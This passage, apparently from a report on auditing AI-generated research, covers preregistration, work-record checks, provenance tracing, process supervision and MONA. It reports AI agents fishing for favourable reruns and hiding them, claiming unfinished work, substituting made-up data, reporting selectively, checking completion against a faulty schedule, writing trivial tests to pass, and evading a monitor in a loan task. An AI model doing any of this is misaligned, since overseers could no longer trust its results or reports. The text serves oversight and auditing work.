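The stopping rule matters even for an analyst who uses only one specification. If the analyst tests for an effect after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

The number of runs needs a firm limit because agents overshoot their own plans. Claude Code, one of the two agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested, planned about 20 specifications per run and ran 2.6 times as many. For a forecast, this part of the plan would set how many times to ask the model and how to combine the answers. It would also stop an AI scientist system from repeating an experiment and reporting only the most favorable run.

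Alizadeh and colleagues also show why the plan needs a decision rule. When they told Claude Code to select results that fit the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. For Codex, the other agent, that share rose only from 15% to 25%.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute much of the change in Claude Code to missing decision rules. Only 8 of its 20 plans contained a decision rule, down from 11 under neutral instructions. But Claude Code declared support in 18 of the 20 runs, which must include at least six of the eight with a rule. A rule gives little protection if the analyst writes it after learning which answer to favor. The person who commissions the analysis, or a separate reviewer, should set or approve the rule.

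When an AI model also supplies the data, for example by classifying thousands of documents, its settings belong in the plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for experiments that use AI models as subjects. Researchers state the exact model version, the full prompt, the rules for handling refusals and the number of prompts they tried beforehand. Vaccaro tested 2,430 combinations of such choices in an experiment on whether an irrelevant number influences models' estimates. The measured influence ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

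### Making the commitment hold

One way to protect a time stamp against tampering is to run the plan through a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the plan gives a different string. If an outside registry holds the original string and its date, anyone can check whether the plan has changed.

A valid time stamp doesn't show that the analyst wrote the plan before seeing the results. A nap experiment takes months, so a team can't easily run it in secret before proposing it. An AI agent can analyze an existing dataset and then register whichever specification worked best, all in a few hours. It could also register 20 plans and later reveal only the one that worked, unless the registry makes every plan public.

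The surest protection is to fix the plan before the thing it will be tested on exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) does this for studies that use a language model to label data. The researcher registers the whole procedure, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody can tune the prompt to that model before registering.

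They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to identify AI-written reviews among peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. In the other, models had to say which of two days' meals had fewer calories, and the second day should have had fewer about half the time. A prompt or setting that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the meals.

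The threshold for a false effect on the meals was only 53%, when the truth was about 50%. Random guessing on the 100 pairs of days would reach it about 31% of the time, so luck may explain some of the false effects that carried over. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, and six of the seven settings that had produced false effects on the previous model failed on the first eligible new one.

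Whoever commissions an analysis of existing data can withhold the results until the plan is final. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) does this with AI agents that reanalyze 324 papers. The agents that prepare the data are not allowed to test the effect under study, and another agent fixes the list of specifications before any agent estimates the alternatives. The agents must actually be kept separate, because in trial runs without separation, Gao and Xiao (2026) found in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that agents located and copied one another's work.

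As in backtests, the model may already know the results from its training. In early runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled the published findings of a well-known study instead of analyzing its data. New or unpublished data are therefore much better for a blind plan.

A plan with one specification can also be honest but unrepresentative, because another reasonable specification might give the opposite answer. Gao and Xiao have one agent list the defensible choices and another reject the invalid ones and choose the statistical test, all before any estimate exists. Other agents then run every remaining combination and check the code. In ten published management studies, the direction of the effect mostly held up across these combinations, but its statistical significance often didn't. The process cost tens of dollars per paper, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for it when an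 important decision depends on the result.

### Leaving room for discovery

The main objection to fixed plans is that they block discovery. An agent studying the ferry subsidy might notice that most closures involved lines with a single old boat. Nobody had planned to look for that, but it could be the most useful finding in the report.

The agent can still report the old-boat finding if it labels it *exploratory*, meaning that the idea came from the data. Vaccaro's template requires this label and reserves the usual statistical tests for *confirmatory* analyses, which the researcher planned in advance. A reviewer would treat the old-boat finding as a lead and ask whether it is plausible, how many other patterns the agent looked at, and what new data could test it. The planned analysis would still have to meet the stricter standard.

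Part of the existing data can sometimes provide that test. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) lets agents search freely and then evaluates what they found on data kept out of the search. If an agent tests 100 false leads on the reserved data, only about five should pass at the 5% level. The agent gets one attempt per lead, because repeated attempts would make the reserved data part of the search. Setting data aside also leaves less to search, which is a drawback in a study of only 50 ferry lines.

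Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that uses all the data and needs no advance plan. It works because an AI agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They rerun the agent on random portions of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Suppose it does so 30% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when that analysis looks at least as favorable as it did originally. The correction then doubles the p-value, because a favorable result makes the agent twice as likely to choose the analysis. A p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

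In simulations, this reduced the false positive rate to roughly the intended 5%. The method depends on the agent describing its analysis accurately, and it doesn't correct for a person who keeps rewriting the prompt after seeing results. It also works poorly for very open requests such as "find me something interesting", because the agent may choose a different analysis almost every time, and the original could take a great many reruns to reappear.

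## Checking the data, the code and the work record

A plan made in advance only helps if someone later checks that the analyst followed it. The finished document is poor evidence of that, because the analyst chose what went into it. Better evidence comes from the *work record*, which consists of the logs, code, intermediate results and discarded attempts that an AI system left while producing the analysis.

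*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a training method, giving each 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

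Both models reported better results than these. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs, relying on chance to raise the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned these reruns only in passing, and only for some measures. Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Both models also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. The transcripts exposed the problem. Checking the write-ups sentence by sentence would not have, because almost nothing in them was directly untrue.

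That evidence comes from two models on one task, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine AI agents write follow-up papers on 15 open problems, nearly all proposed by scientists with ties to US national laboratories. An AI judge with access to the agents' files failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity. In 90 cases the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed.

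The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it failed any one item, and many of the mismatches were small. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the judge's reasons. One agent reported 400 passes through its training data when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repetitions after running nine. The number of papers that pass also depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, a second AI judge passed 12, while the original passed 6.

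### What two AI scientist systems left out

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much seeing the work record helps a reviewer. They studied the second version of The AI Scientist and a similar open-source system, Agent Laboratory.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each example was a row of colored shapes labeled "accept" or "reject". A hidden rule determined the label by combining conditions, for example that the row had exactly three triangles and that its fourth symbol was red. The systems had to develop a program that predicted the labels. Luo and colleagues then looked for four faults.

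*Benchmark choice.* The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory were each asked to choose four of 20 datasets, which came in five tiers of difficulty and were listed under random code names. When the list included the best score so far on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones, The AI Scientist took 47% of its choices from the easiest tier, compared with 18% when it didn't see the scores. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list.

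*Data leakage.* Researchers hold back part of their data, the *test set*, to measure a finished program on new examples. A program that learns from the test set will score too well. Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program that had not learned from them should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither of the systems they tested, The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, used the test set while developing its program. But in 5 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and three of those runs scored 100%. It sometimes failed to disclose this in its paper. Agent Laboratory made similar replacements in two runs and disclosed neither.

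Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist for metric misuse, which here means reporting whichever measure makes the results look better. The systems could report two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colors. The researchers corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower. They found no sign that either system favored the measure that came out higher, but the choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs.

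Selective reporting was the clearest failure. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each project, ranked so that the one with the best scores during development also had the best test score. Then they reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored the test set would have kept choosing the same candidate. The AI Scientist chose the candidate with the best development scores 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It never chose the candidate with the worst development scores before the reversal, but did so 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best development scores 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it.

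A reader of the resulting paper would see one experiment with a good score and could not know about the other four. To test this, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each fault, 100 with the fault and 100 without. They planted faults where too few had occurred naturally. An AI model then looked for the fault using either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
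|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Judging from the paper alone was practically no better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. It had a detection rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 44%. Adding the logs and code raised the detection rate to 78% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 30%. (*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) quotes accuracies of 53.7% without the logs and code and 81.5% with them, apparently from a later version of the study.) A 30% false-alarm rate is still too high for a verdict, because if one project in ten had the fault, more than three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

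The model was a fairly light one from 2025, and checkers have improved a great deal since. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on policy evaluations and found that, on cases with a single error, the best detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in roughly 18 months. Even the best checker still needs the work record, because it can't find a discarded run in a paper that never mentions one.

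### What a program can check

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, because a report that fails them may not be worth checking further. At each step, a program can do part of the checking, but the rest requires judgment.

| Step | What a program can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Does the reference exist? | Does it support the claim? |
| Numbers | Does the value match the entry it is supposed to come from? | Is the value plausible? |
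| Code | Does a rerun give the same result? | Does the code carry out the method described? |
| Discarded runs | How many runs are in the log? | Was there a good reason to leave each one out? |
| Data | Are there duplicates, gaps or impossible values? | Can these data answer the question? |

The first step in checking references is to confirm that they exist, which would have exposed the invented ones in Deloitte's Australian report. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an automatic audit that checks that the file for each reference exists and that the article cites it. An article could pass this audit and still cite a real study of Norwegian ferries for a claim about Scottish ones. A person or a capable model has to read the relevant passage in each source to check that it supports the claim.

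### Tracing the numbers

A *provenance check* tests whether each number or claim comes from its supposed source. Searching the agent's files for the number works badly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers by hand and found 53 with no proper support. Six of these were missing from the files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One agent reported an average error that was really the standard deviation from another run. In another case, the only match for a reported cost multiplier of 1.57 was a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Searching for the value accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

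Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files, then repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers to check whether the match could be a coincidence. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were sound. But it certified only about a quarter of the reported results, and most of the rest were sound too, so a failed check is a reason to ask about a number, not to accuse anyone. An AI model given the same evidence recognized nearly all the sound numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. In a separate test, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were sound.

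Tracing is easier if the agent has to name the source of every number as it writes. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a system that requires this. Dong built clean and faulty versions of 74 small scientific reports, each with its program, run log and results file. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, the results file and the log disagreed somewhere. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value into all three, either 1,000 times too large or off by 5%.

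The provenance check flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the 25 consistent fabrications. An AI auditor from a different company than the model that wrote the code flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the program. In one case, the calculation gave 1 and the report gave 1,000.

The two methods miss different faults because they compare different things. A provenance check compares one record with another, exactly and as often as needed, but it misses an error that appears in every record. The AI auditor compares a reported value with what it should be, so it can only check values it is able to calculate, and it sometimes calculates them wrongly. Two of its 23 correct flags relied on incorrect arithmetic. It also flagged 12 of the 74 clean reports, although 8 of those flags identified real mistakes Dong had made in preparing the reports. Dong's examples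 were small enough to work through by hand, so the auditor would probably catch fewer fabrications in a project with thousands of files.

### Rerunning the code

Rerunning the program is the direct way to catch a fabricated number that matches across files, because the code won't produce a number that was just typed into three of them. The checker still has to decide how closely the rerun must match the reported results. Dong's reruns missed four faults in values near zero because the changes were smaller than the difference the comparison software allows by default.

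A rerun can also produce a matching number by measuring the wrong thing. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a case in which a rerun replaced the intended measurement with something else, and its timings still fell within the accepted range. The substitution was visible only in the execution record. A reviewer should therefore check which program ran, on which data and with which settings, before comparing results.

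*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors fill in a table linking each main result to the code that produces it. An AI agent runs the code where it can, compares the output with the paper and lists the results it could not verify. A person reviews every problem the agent reports before the authors have to respond, which protects them from false alarms.

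A successful rerun shows that the code produces the number, but code with the wrong formula will produce the same wrong number every time. Someone still has to read the code, and the reviewer's instructions make a large difference. Dong had an AI auditor read scientific programs eight times each. The auditor's task description covered a whole research problem, although each program was supposed to handle only one step. The auditor flagged 88% of the defective programs but also 69% of the correct ones, sometimes because the rest of the problem was missing. After Dong rewrote the description to cover only the single step, the auditor flagged 73% of the defective programs and 36% of the correct ones.

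### Counting the discarded runs

The next step is to compare the number of runs in the log with the number in the report. Epoch AI's two models would have failed this check. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. A gain of 1.5 points reported from that best run would then be no evidence of improvement.

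The reviewer should also check the completed runs against the original plan, not the agent's own list of runs. Lee and colleagues describe how Fable 5 planned to test four versions of a method at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check completion against the faulty schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs finished even though four planned experiments had never started.

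An analyst can have an honest reason for leaving out a run, such as a crash or a corrupt input file. The analyst should still list the run and give the reason, so that the reviewer can check whether the excluded runs have anything in common besides disappointing results.

### Checking the data

Dong ran a similar comparison on data, using 280 extracts of 120 rows each from four tables of physical measurements. Each extract came with a description of what the columns meant and which units they used. Half the extracts had one planted fault, such as duplicated rows, swapped columns or a value in the wrong unit. A program that applied rules based on the descriptions flagged 92 of the 140 faulty extracts, and an AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, leaving a fifth of the faults undetected.

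The program was better at every fault it had a rule for. The AI auditor missed all 20 extracts with duplicated rows because finding them meant comparing many rows with one another, which any spreadsheet program can do. The auditor helped because it understood what the columns meant. In one extract, the average radius of the atoms in a compound was listed as 1.6 picometers. The auditor pointed out that this was impossible because the radii differed by as much as 135 picometers. Someone had converted the average to another unit, and the program had no rule to catch that.

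The program flagged no clean extracts, and the AI auditor flagged 4 of 140. Another AI model, which had written the code in Dong's other tests, flagged 67 clean extracts. For at least 48 of them, it made a false claim about the file, such as a wrong number of rows. A reviewer should therefore test an AI auditor on data known to be sound before relying on its flags.

Data without errors can still be wrong for the question. Suppose an agent studying the ferry subsidy uses a register of operating licenses. Every entry may be accurate, but some lines could keep a license for years after their last sailing, and they might renew it because of the subsidy. The agent would then wrongly conclude that the subsidy keeps lines running. The made-up datasets in Luo and colleagues' study are another example, since they could have passed any check for gaps or duplicates. Catching this kind of fault takes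 someone who knows the field, and it's easier if that person has set out what the data must contain before the work begins, as Lee and colleagues asked scientists to do for each problem.

### When the record can't be trusted

All these checks assume that the record is complete and honest, but the system under review usually writes much of it. *Into the Unknown* reports that 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, even though the instructions specified what to provide. Missing items included dated plans and logs for individual runs. A reviewer who asks for a run log and doesn't get one should treat the runs as unverified, however good the paper is.

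Alfaqeeh and colleagues count only machine-written result files as evidence and ignore the agent's notes and prose. This rule is sensible, but an agent that controls the code can make it write a false result. It is safer for the platform that runs the agent to keep its own log where the agent can't edit it. The reviewer can then compare that log with the agent's account and rerun the code behind the important results on a separate machine.

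Independent logs can be wrong too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines two public rankings of AI agents. In a customer-service test for an airline, one agent appeared to trail another by 13 points. The trailing agent often ended conversations in a way that never triggered the grading program, so only about half of its attempts were graded, and the system stored the rest as failures. Grading those attempts closed the gap. Liu also found records that listed the grader's actions as the agent's. Neither problem produced an error message. Simple precautions would have helped, such as reporting the share of attempts graded and labeling each recorded action with who took it.

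*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a record in which an auditor could find, for each claim, the evidence, the step that introduced the claim and the test that led the system to accept or reject it. By the paper's own account, such a record would not prevent fabrication, and it's worthwhile only if it saves reviewers effort.

### Cost and confidentiality

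The computing time is modest. Generating the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours, or about 14 hours per paper, and evaluating them took 63 hours, or about half an hour per paper. Prices are also falling. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the cheapest way to detect half of the errors in their test cost about one-ninetieth of what it had a year earlier.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues couldn't complete their check on 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because the files were too big or took too long to search. Sampling helps when a full check is impractical. If a tenth of a report's numbers are unsupported, tracing 20 chosen at random gives an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. The sample needs to be random. Claude Opus 5.5 did well when the AI judge checked a few prominent numbers in each paper, but the stricter program could certify only 14% of all the numbers in Opus's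 papers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect Opus's less prominent numbers were less reliable, but they haven't confirmed this.

Confidentiality is harder to solve with money. A work record can contain patient data, trade secrets or a model's private reasoning, so its owner may refuse to publish it. The usual compromise is to let an outside reviewer see the material under a nondisclosure agreement. The independent evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on these terms, with access to the model's raw chain of thought. METR disclosed at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication.

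## Checking the reasoning step by step

A report's conclusion can fail to follow from its evidence even when every number traces to its source and the code runs correctly. In the ferry example, the assessment gave a 65% chance that at least 40 of 50 subsidized lines would survive, although only 70% of similar lines survive without a subsidy. If the lines succeed or fail independently, that estimate requires the subsidy to raise each line's chance of survival to about 81%. A reviewer can look for the step that supports this 11-point increase.

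Process supervision builds step-by-step checks of reasoning into how developers train and evaluate AI systems. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is right.

### Ought's proposal

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process supervision in a 2022 essay for Ought. At the outcome end of the spectrum they describe, developers adjust every part of a system to improve one overall result. One example is MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without human data. One of its parts looks like a model of the game, but training shaped that part only to help choose winning moves, so it may not describe the game in a way people could check. At the process end, people understand what each part does and why the parts fit together.

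Most systems fall somewhere between training on outcomes and training on process. Developers could train an AI business adviser on which past decisions made money. They could instead train it to propose decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools, judges to be good in advance. A mixed version would let the supervisor draw up a shortlist and then use an opaque prediction of profit to choose from it.

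The hard part is breaking a long task into short ones that someone can judge separately. In Ought's example, a person deciding whether to take iron supplements first settles which supplement and which benefit they mean, then searches for studies. For each study, they ask whether the participants were similar to them, whether it was a randomized trial and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. They discard the studies that fail and combine the rest. If none are left, they relax the question and search again. Someone else could check any of these steps without waiting to see how the supplements affect the person's health.

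Besides helping with work that has no timely outcomes, process supervision would make AI systems less likely to game their measures of success, according to Stuhlmüller and Byun. A system trained to raise such a measure has an incentive to raise it by any means, including tampering with the measurement.

They also admit that training all the parts together on the final result would "almost always do better" on any single metric. Systems trained that way had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. But such training also blurs the role of each part, until nobody can judge the parts separately. The performance advantage matters less when reviewing an analysis before the outcome is known, because developers have no final result to train on for a ten-year forecast.

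### How a process reward model works

A *process reward model* is trained to score each step of another model's reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) built one for grade-school problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Annotators read solutions written by a language model and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that had to be undone to reach the right answer. The researchers labeled every step before the mistake correct and the rest incorrect. They discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. They then trained a language model to predict the labels.

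Developers can use the finished model's scores to choose among solutions. Uesato and colleagues generated 96 solutions to each problem and used the scores to select one. Developers can also use the scores as rewards in training.

Developers have to combine the step scores to rank whole solutions. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies them. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gives each a 95% chance of being correct. The solution's score is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. If one step drops to 50%, the score falls to 0.41. The average would fall only from 0.95 to 0.86, so the solution would still look good.

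Averages mislead even more in long arguments. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be correct. On average 99 of them will be, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only about 37%.

Multiplying the steps' scores makes sense for a proof, which fails if any step fails. But a policy assessment may offer several separate reasons for its conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 70% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 91%. Multiplying the scores gives 49%, which is the chance that both are sound. The reviewer therefore has to work out how the steps depend on one another before combining their scores.

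*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes how step checkers go wrong. A checker may accept a solution that contains a false step, reject a correct step, or detect that a solution is faulty but flag the wrong step. In the last case, an author who trusted the checker would rewrite a sound passage. Checkers also need a rule for steps that follow logically from an earlier mistake. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step checking on difficult mathematics, counts these steps as incorrect too, but for someone revising a report, it is more useful to know where the first mistake occurred.

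Human labels are expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes. One common method has a model continue from a given step many times and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This requires a known answer, and it overrates a bad step if the model recovers from it. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels from the proof checker Lean and uses them to train a model that reads ordinary mathematical prose, but no equivalent checker exists for analyses of subjects like ferry subsidies.

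### The early results

Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained to imitate complete human solutions with one trained only to reach the right answer. The two gave wrong answers at similar rates, 22.3% and 23.5%, but their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, 11.4% of the imitating model's contained a faulty step, compared with 19.8% of the answer-trained model's. These rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The answer-trained model's rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough.

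One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The answer-trained model correctly gave 12, but its solution included the claim that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". Its training rewarded only the final answer, so this error carried no penalty.

Uesato and colleagues' best system cut wrong answers to 12.7% and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%. It was also trained to imitate human solutions, but its reward model had learned only from final answers. A reward model trained this way agreed with people's labels for individual steps more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead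 to right answers.

Their scores also worked well for identifying doubtful cases. When one system declined the 30% of problems where its best solution scored lowest, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A review office could similarly use scores to decide which analyses a person should read first.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder problems and far more data, collecting 800,000 step labels from people. Their best system solved 78% of a representative sample from the MATH test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the advantage grew as the reward models had more solutions to choose from. A larger pool probably contains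 more wrong solutions that look right, which gives a weak reward model more chances to pick one.

OpenAI presented this as a case where the safer method also performed better, and said it was unknown how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

### Right answers that the steps don't support

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found six patterns in how a model trained on final answers reaches correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one, the model tests a rule on a few cases and treats it as true for all. In another, it reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. A *miracle step* is a sudden jump to the correct result after reasoning that doesn't lead there.

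The model may have made many of these jumps because it had memorized the answers from its training text. When Mang and colleagues made it answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its solution was unsound in some other way. They note that this evidence is only correlational.

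Larger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that their small model had solved only by unsound reasoning and gave them to four leading models of 2025. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems.

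Mang and colleagues' remedy was a *rubric*, a list of what a sound solution to a particular problem has to show. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, and a small model learned to score solutions against them from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained one model on these scores and another on final answers, and gave each 1,024 attempts at every problem from a 2024 competition. The rubric-trained model found at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution to 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other.

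Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Mistakes that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more room for small slips. This is a good trade for a reviewer, who can find and fix a slip in a complete derivation but has no reasoning to correct where the derivation jumps.

The rubric model was also better than a general-purpose process reward model at detecting unsound solutions, scoring 0.69 against 0.38 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching faults without raising false alarms. But 17.6% of solutions with a perfect rubric score were unsound. Gemini also judged the final results, so it was partly grading a model trained to meet its own standards, though human checks found its judgments reliable and showed no bias toward the rubric-trained model.

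Whoever commissions an AI-generated analysis could write a rubric before reading it. For the ferry assessment, the rubric might require the report to give the survival rate without a subsidy, justify any change to that rate, and consider closures that money can't prevent, such as those caused by a crew shortage. A report that went straight from the subsidy's terms to 65% would fail, even if 65% later turned out to be a good forecast.

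### What outcome training does to reasoning

Training on outcomes can make a model's stated reasoning worse while its answers improve. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* using chess, where an engine can check a model's claims about a position. They first trained models to write analyses in a fixed format, listing candidate moves with a winning chance for each. They then continued the training in two ways. One rewarded only good moves, while the other, *verifiable process supervision*, also rewarded accurate claims. The table shows the results for one of their two main models.

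| Training | Best move chosen | Average error in stated winning chances | Chosen move is the one it rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| Format, then reward for good moves | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| Format, then reward for good moves and accurate claims | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

After training on moves alone, the model contradicted its own analysis more than two-thirds of the time. The scoring counts a missing winning chance as an error of 100 points, so omissions may account for part of the 73.2-point error. In the other model, agreement fell less, from 96.1% to 72.1%. On grade-school mathematics, rewarding only answers raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that matched the model's own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. Checking the intermediate claims raised that share to 88.9% without reducing accuracy.

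Kim and colleagues also replaced the engine's checks with an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which rated the reasoning for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The chess model began to write informal, thinking-out-loud analyses. The researchers suspect that the judge rewarded self-questioning as a sign of care, whether or not the claims were true. Two other AI judges rated these analyses 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.4 and 3.5 for the engine-checked ones. A reviewer who uses an AI judge should therefore have it check particular claims, because style alone can easily create a general impression of rigor.

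Rewarding a model only for outcomes can also make it better at checking steps, if its task is to check solutions. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had models reason about a solution, label each step and judge whether the final answer was right, but rewarded only the final judgment. Training on 3,200 examples raised one small model's score for locating the first mistake from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100, higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored without special training.

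The two findings are consistent. A chess model can pick a good move without describing the position accurately, so rewarding the move doesn't train it to improve the description. But a checker usually has to find the mistake to know that the answer is wrong, so rewarding correct verdicts also trains it to find mistakes. This benefit disappears when the checker has an easier way to guess the verdict. One of Fan and colleagues' weaker models kept improving at verdicts while its step checking got worse.

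The gains were also smaller on records of AI agents that searched for information or used software tools, where the same small model's accuracy in finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, in which case no single step is clearly wrong. The problem is probably worse for forecasts, since badly reasoned forecasts often come true.

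Emadi proves that the information a final result carries about an early step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in between. If at most 85% of it survives each step, at most 20% is left after ten. Past a certain length, identifying bad early steps from final results alone takes an impractical number of results, so someone has to check the steps along the way. Emadi finds that evenly spaced checks are best when information fades at a constant rate, and that checks should be closer together where it fades faster. A reviewer with time to examine four points in a long report should therefore include some that come before the conclusion.

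### MONA: approval in place of later reward

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses early judgment to train agents that act over several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for later rewards. When choosing step *i*, the agent learns to maximize rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent can therefore learn to take an early step because it makes a later test easier to cheat.

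MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops the later rewards and maximizes rᵢ + aᵢ, where rᵢ is the step's immediate reward and aᵢ is an overseer's advance estimate of how useful the step will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer before anyone sees the results. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings.

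In the coding experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for valid, correct test cases and then for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial test cases and poor programs that passed them. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

The loan test is more worrying for anyone who reviews written reasoning. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

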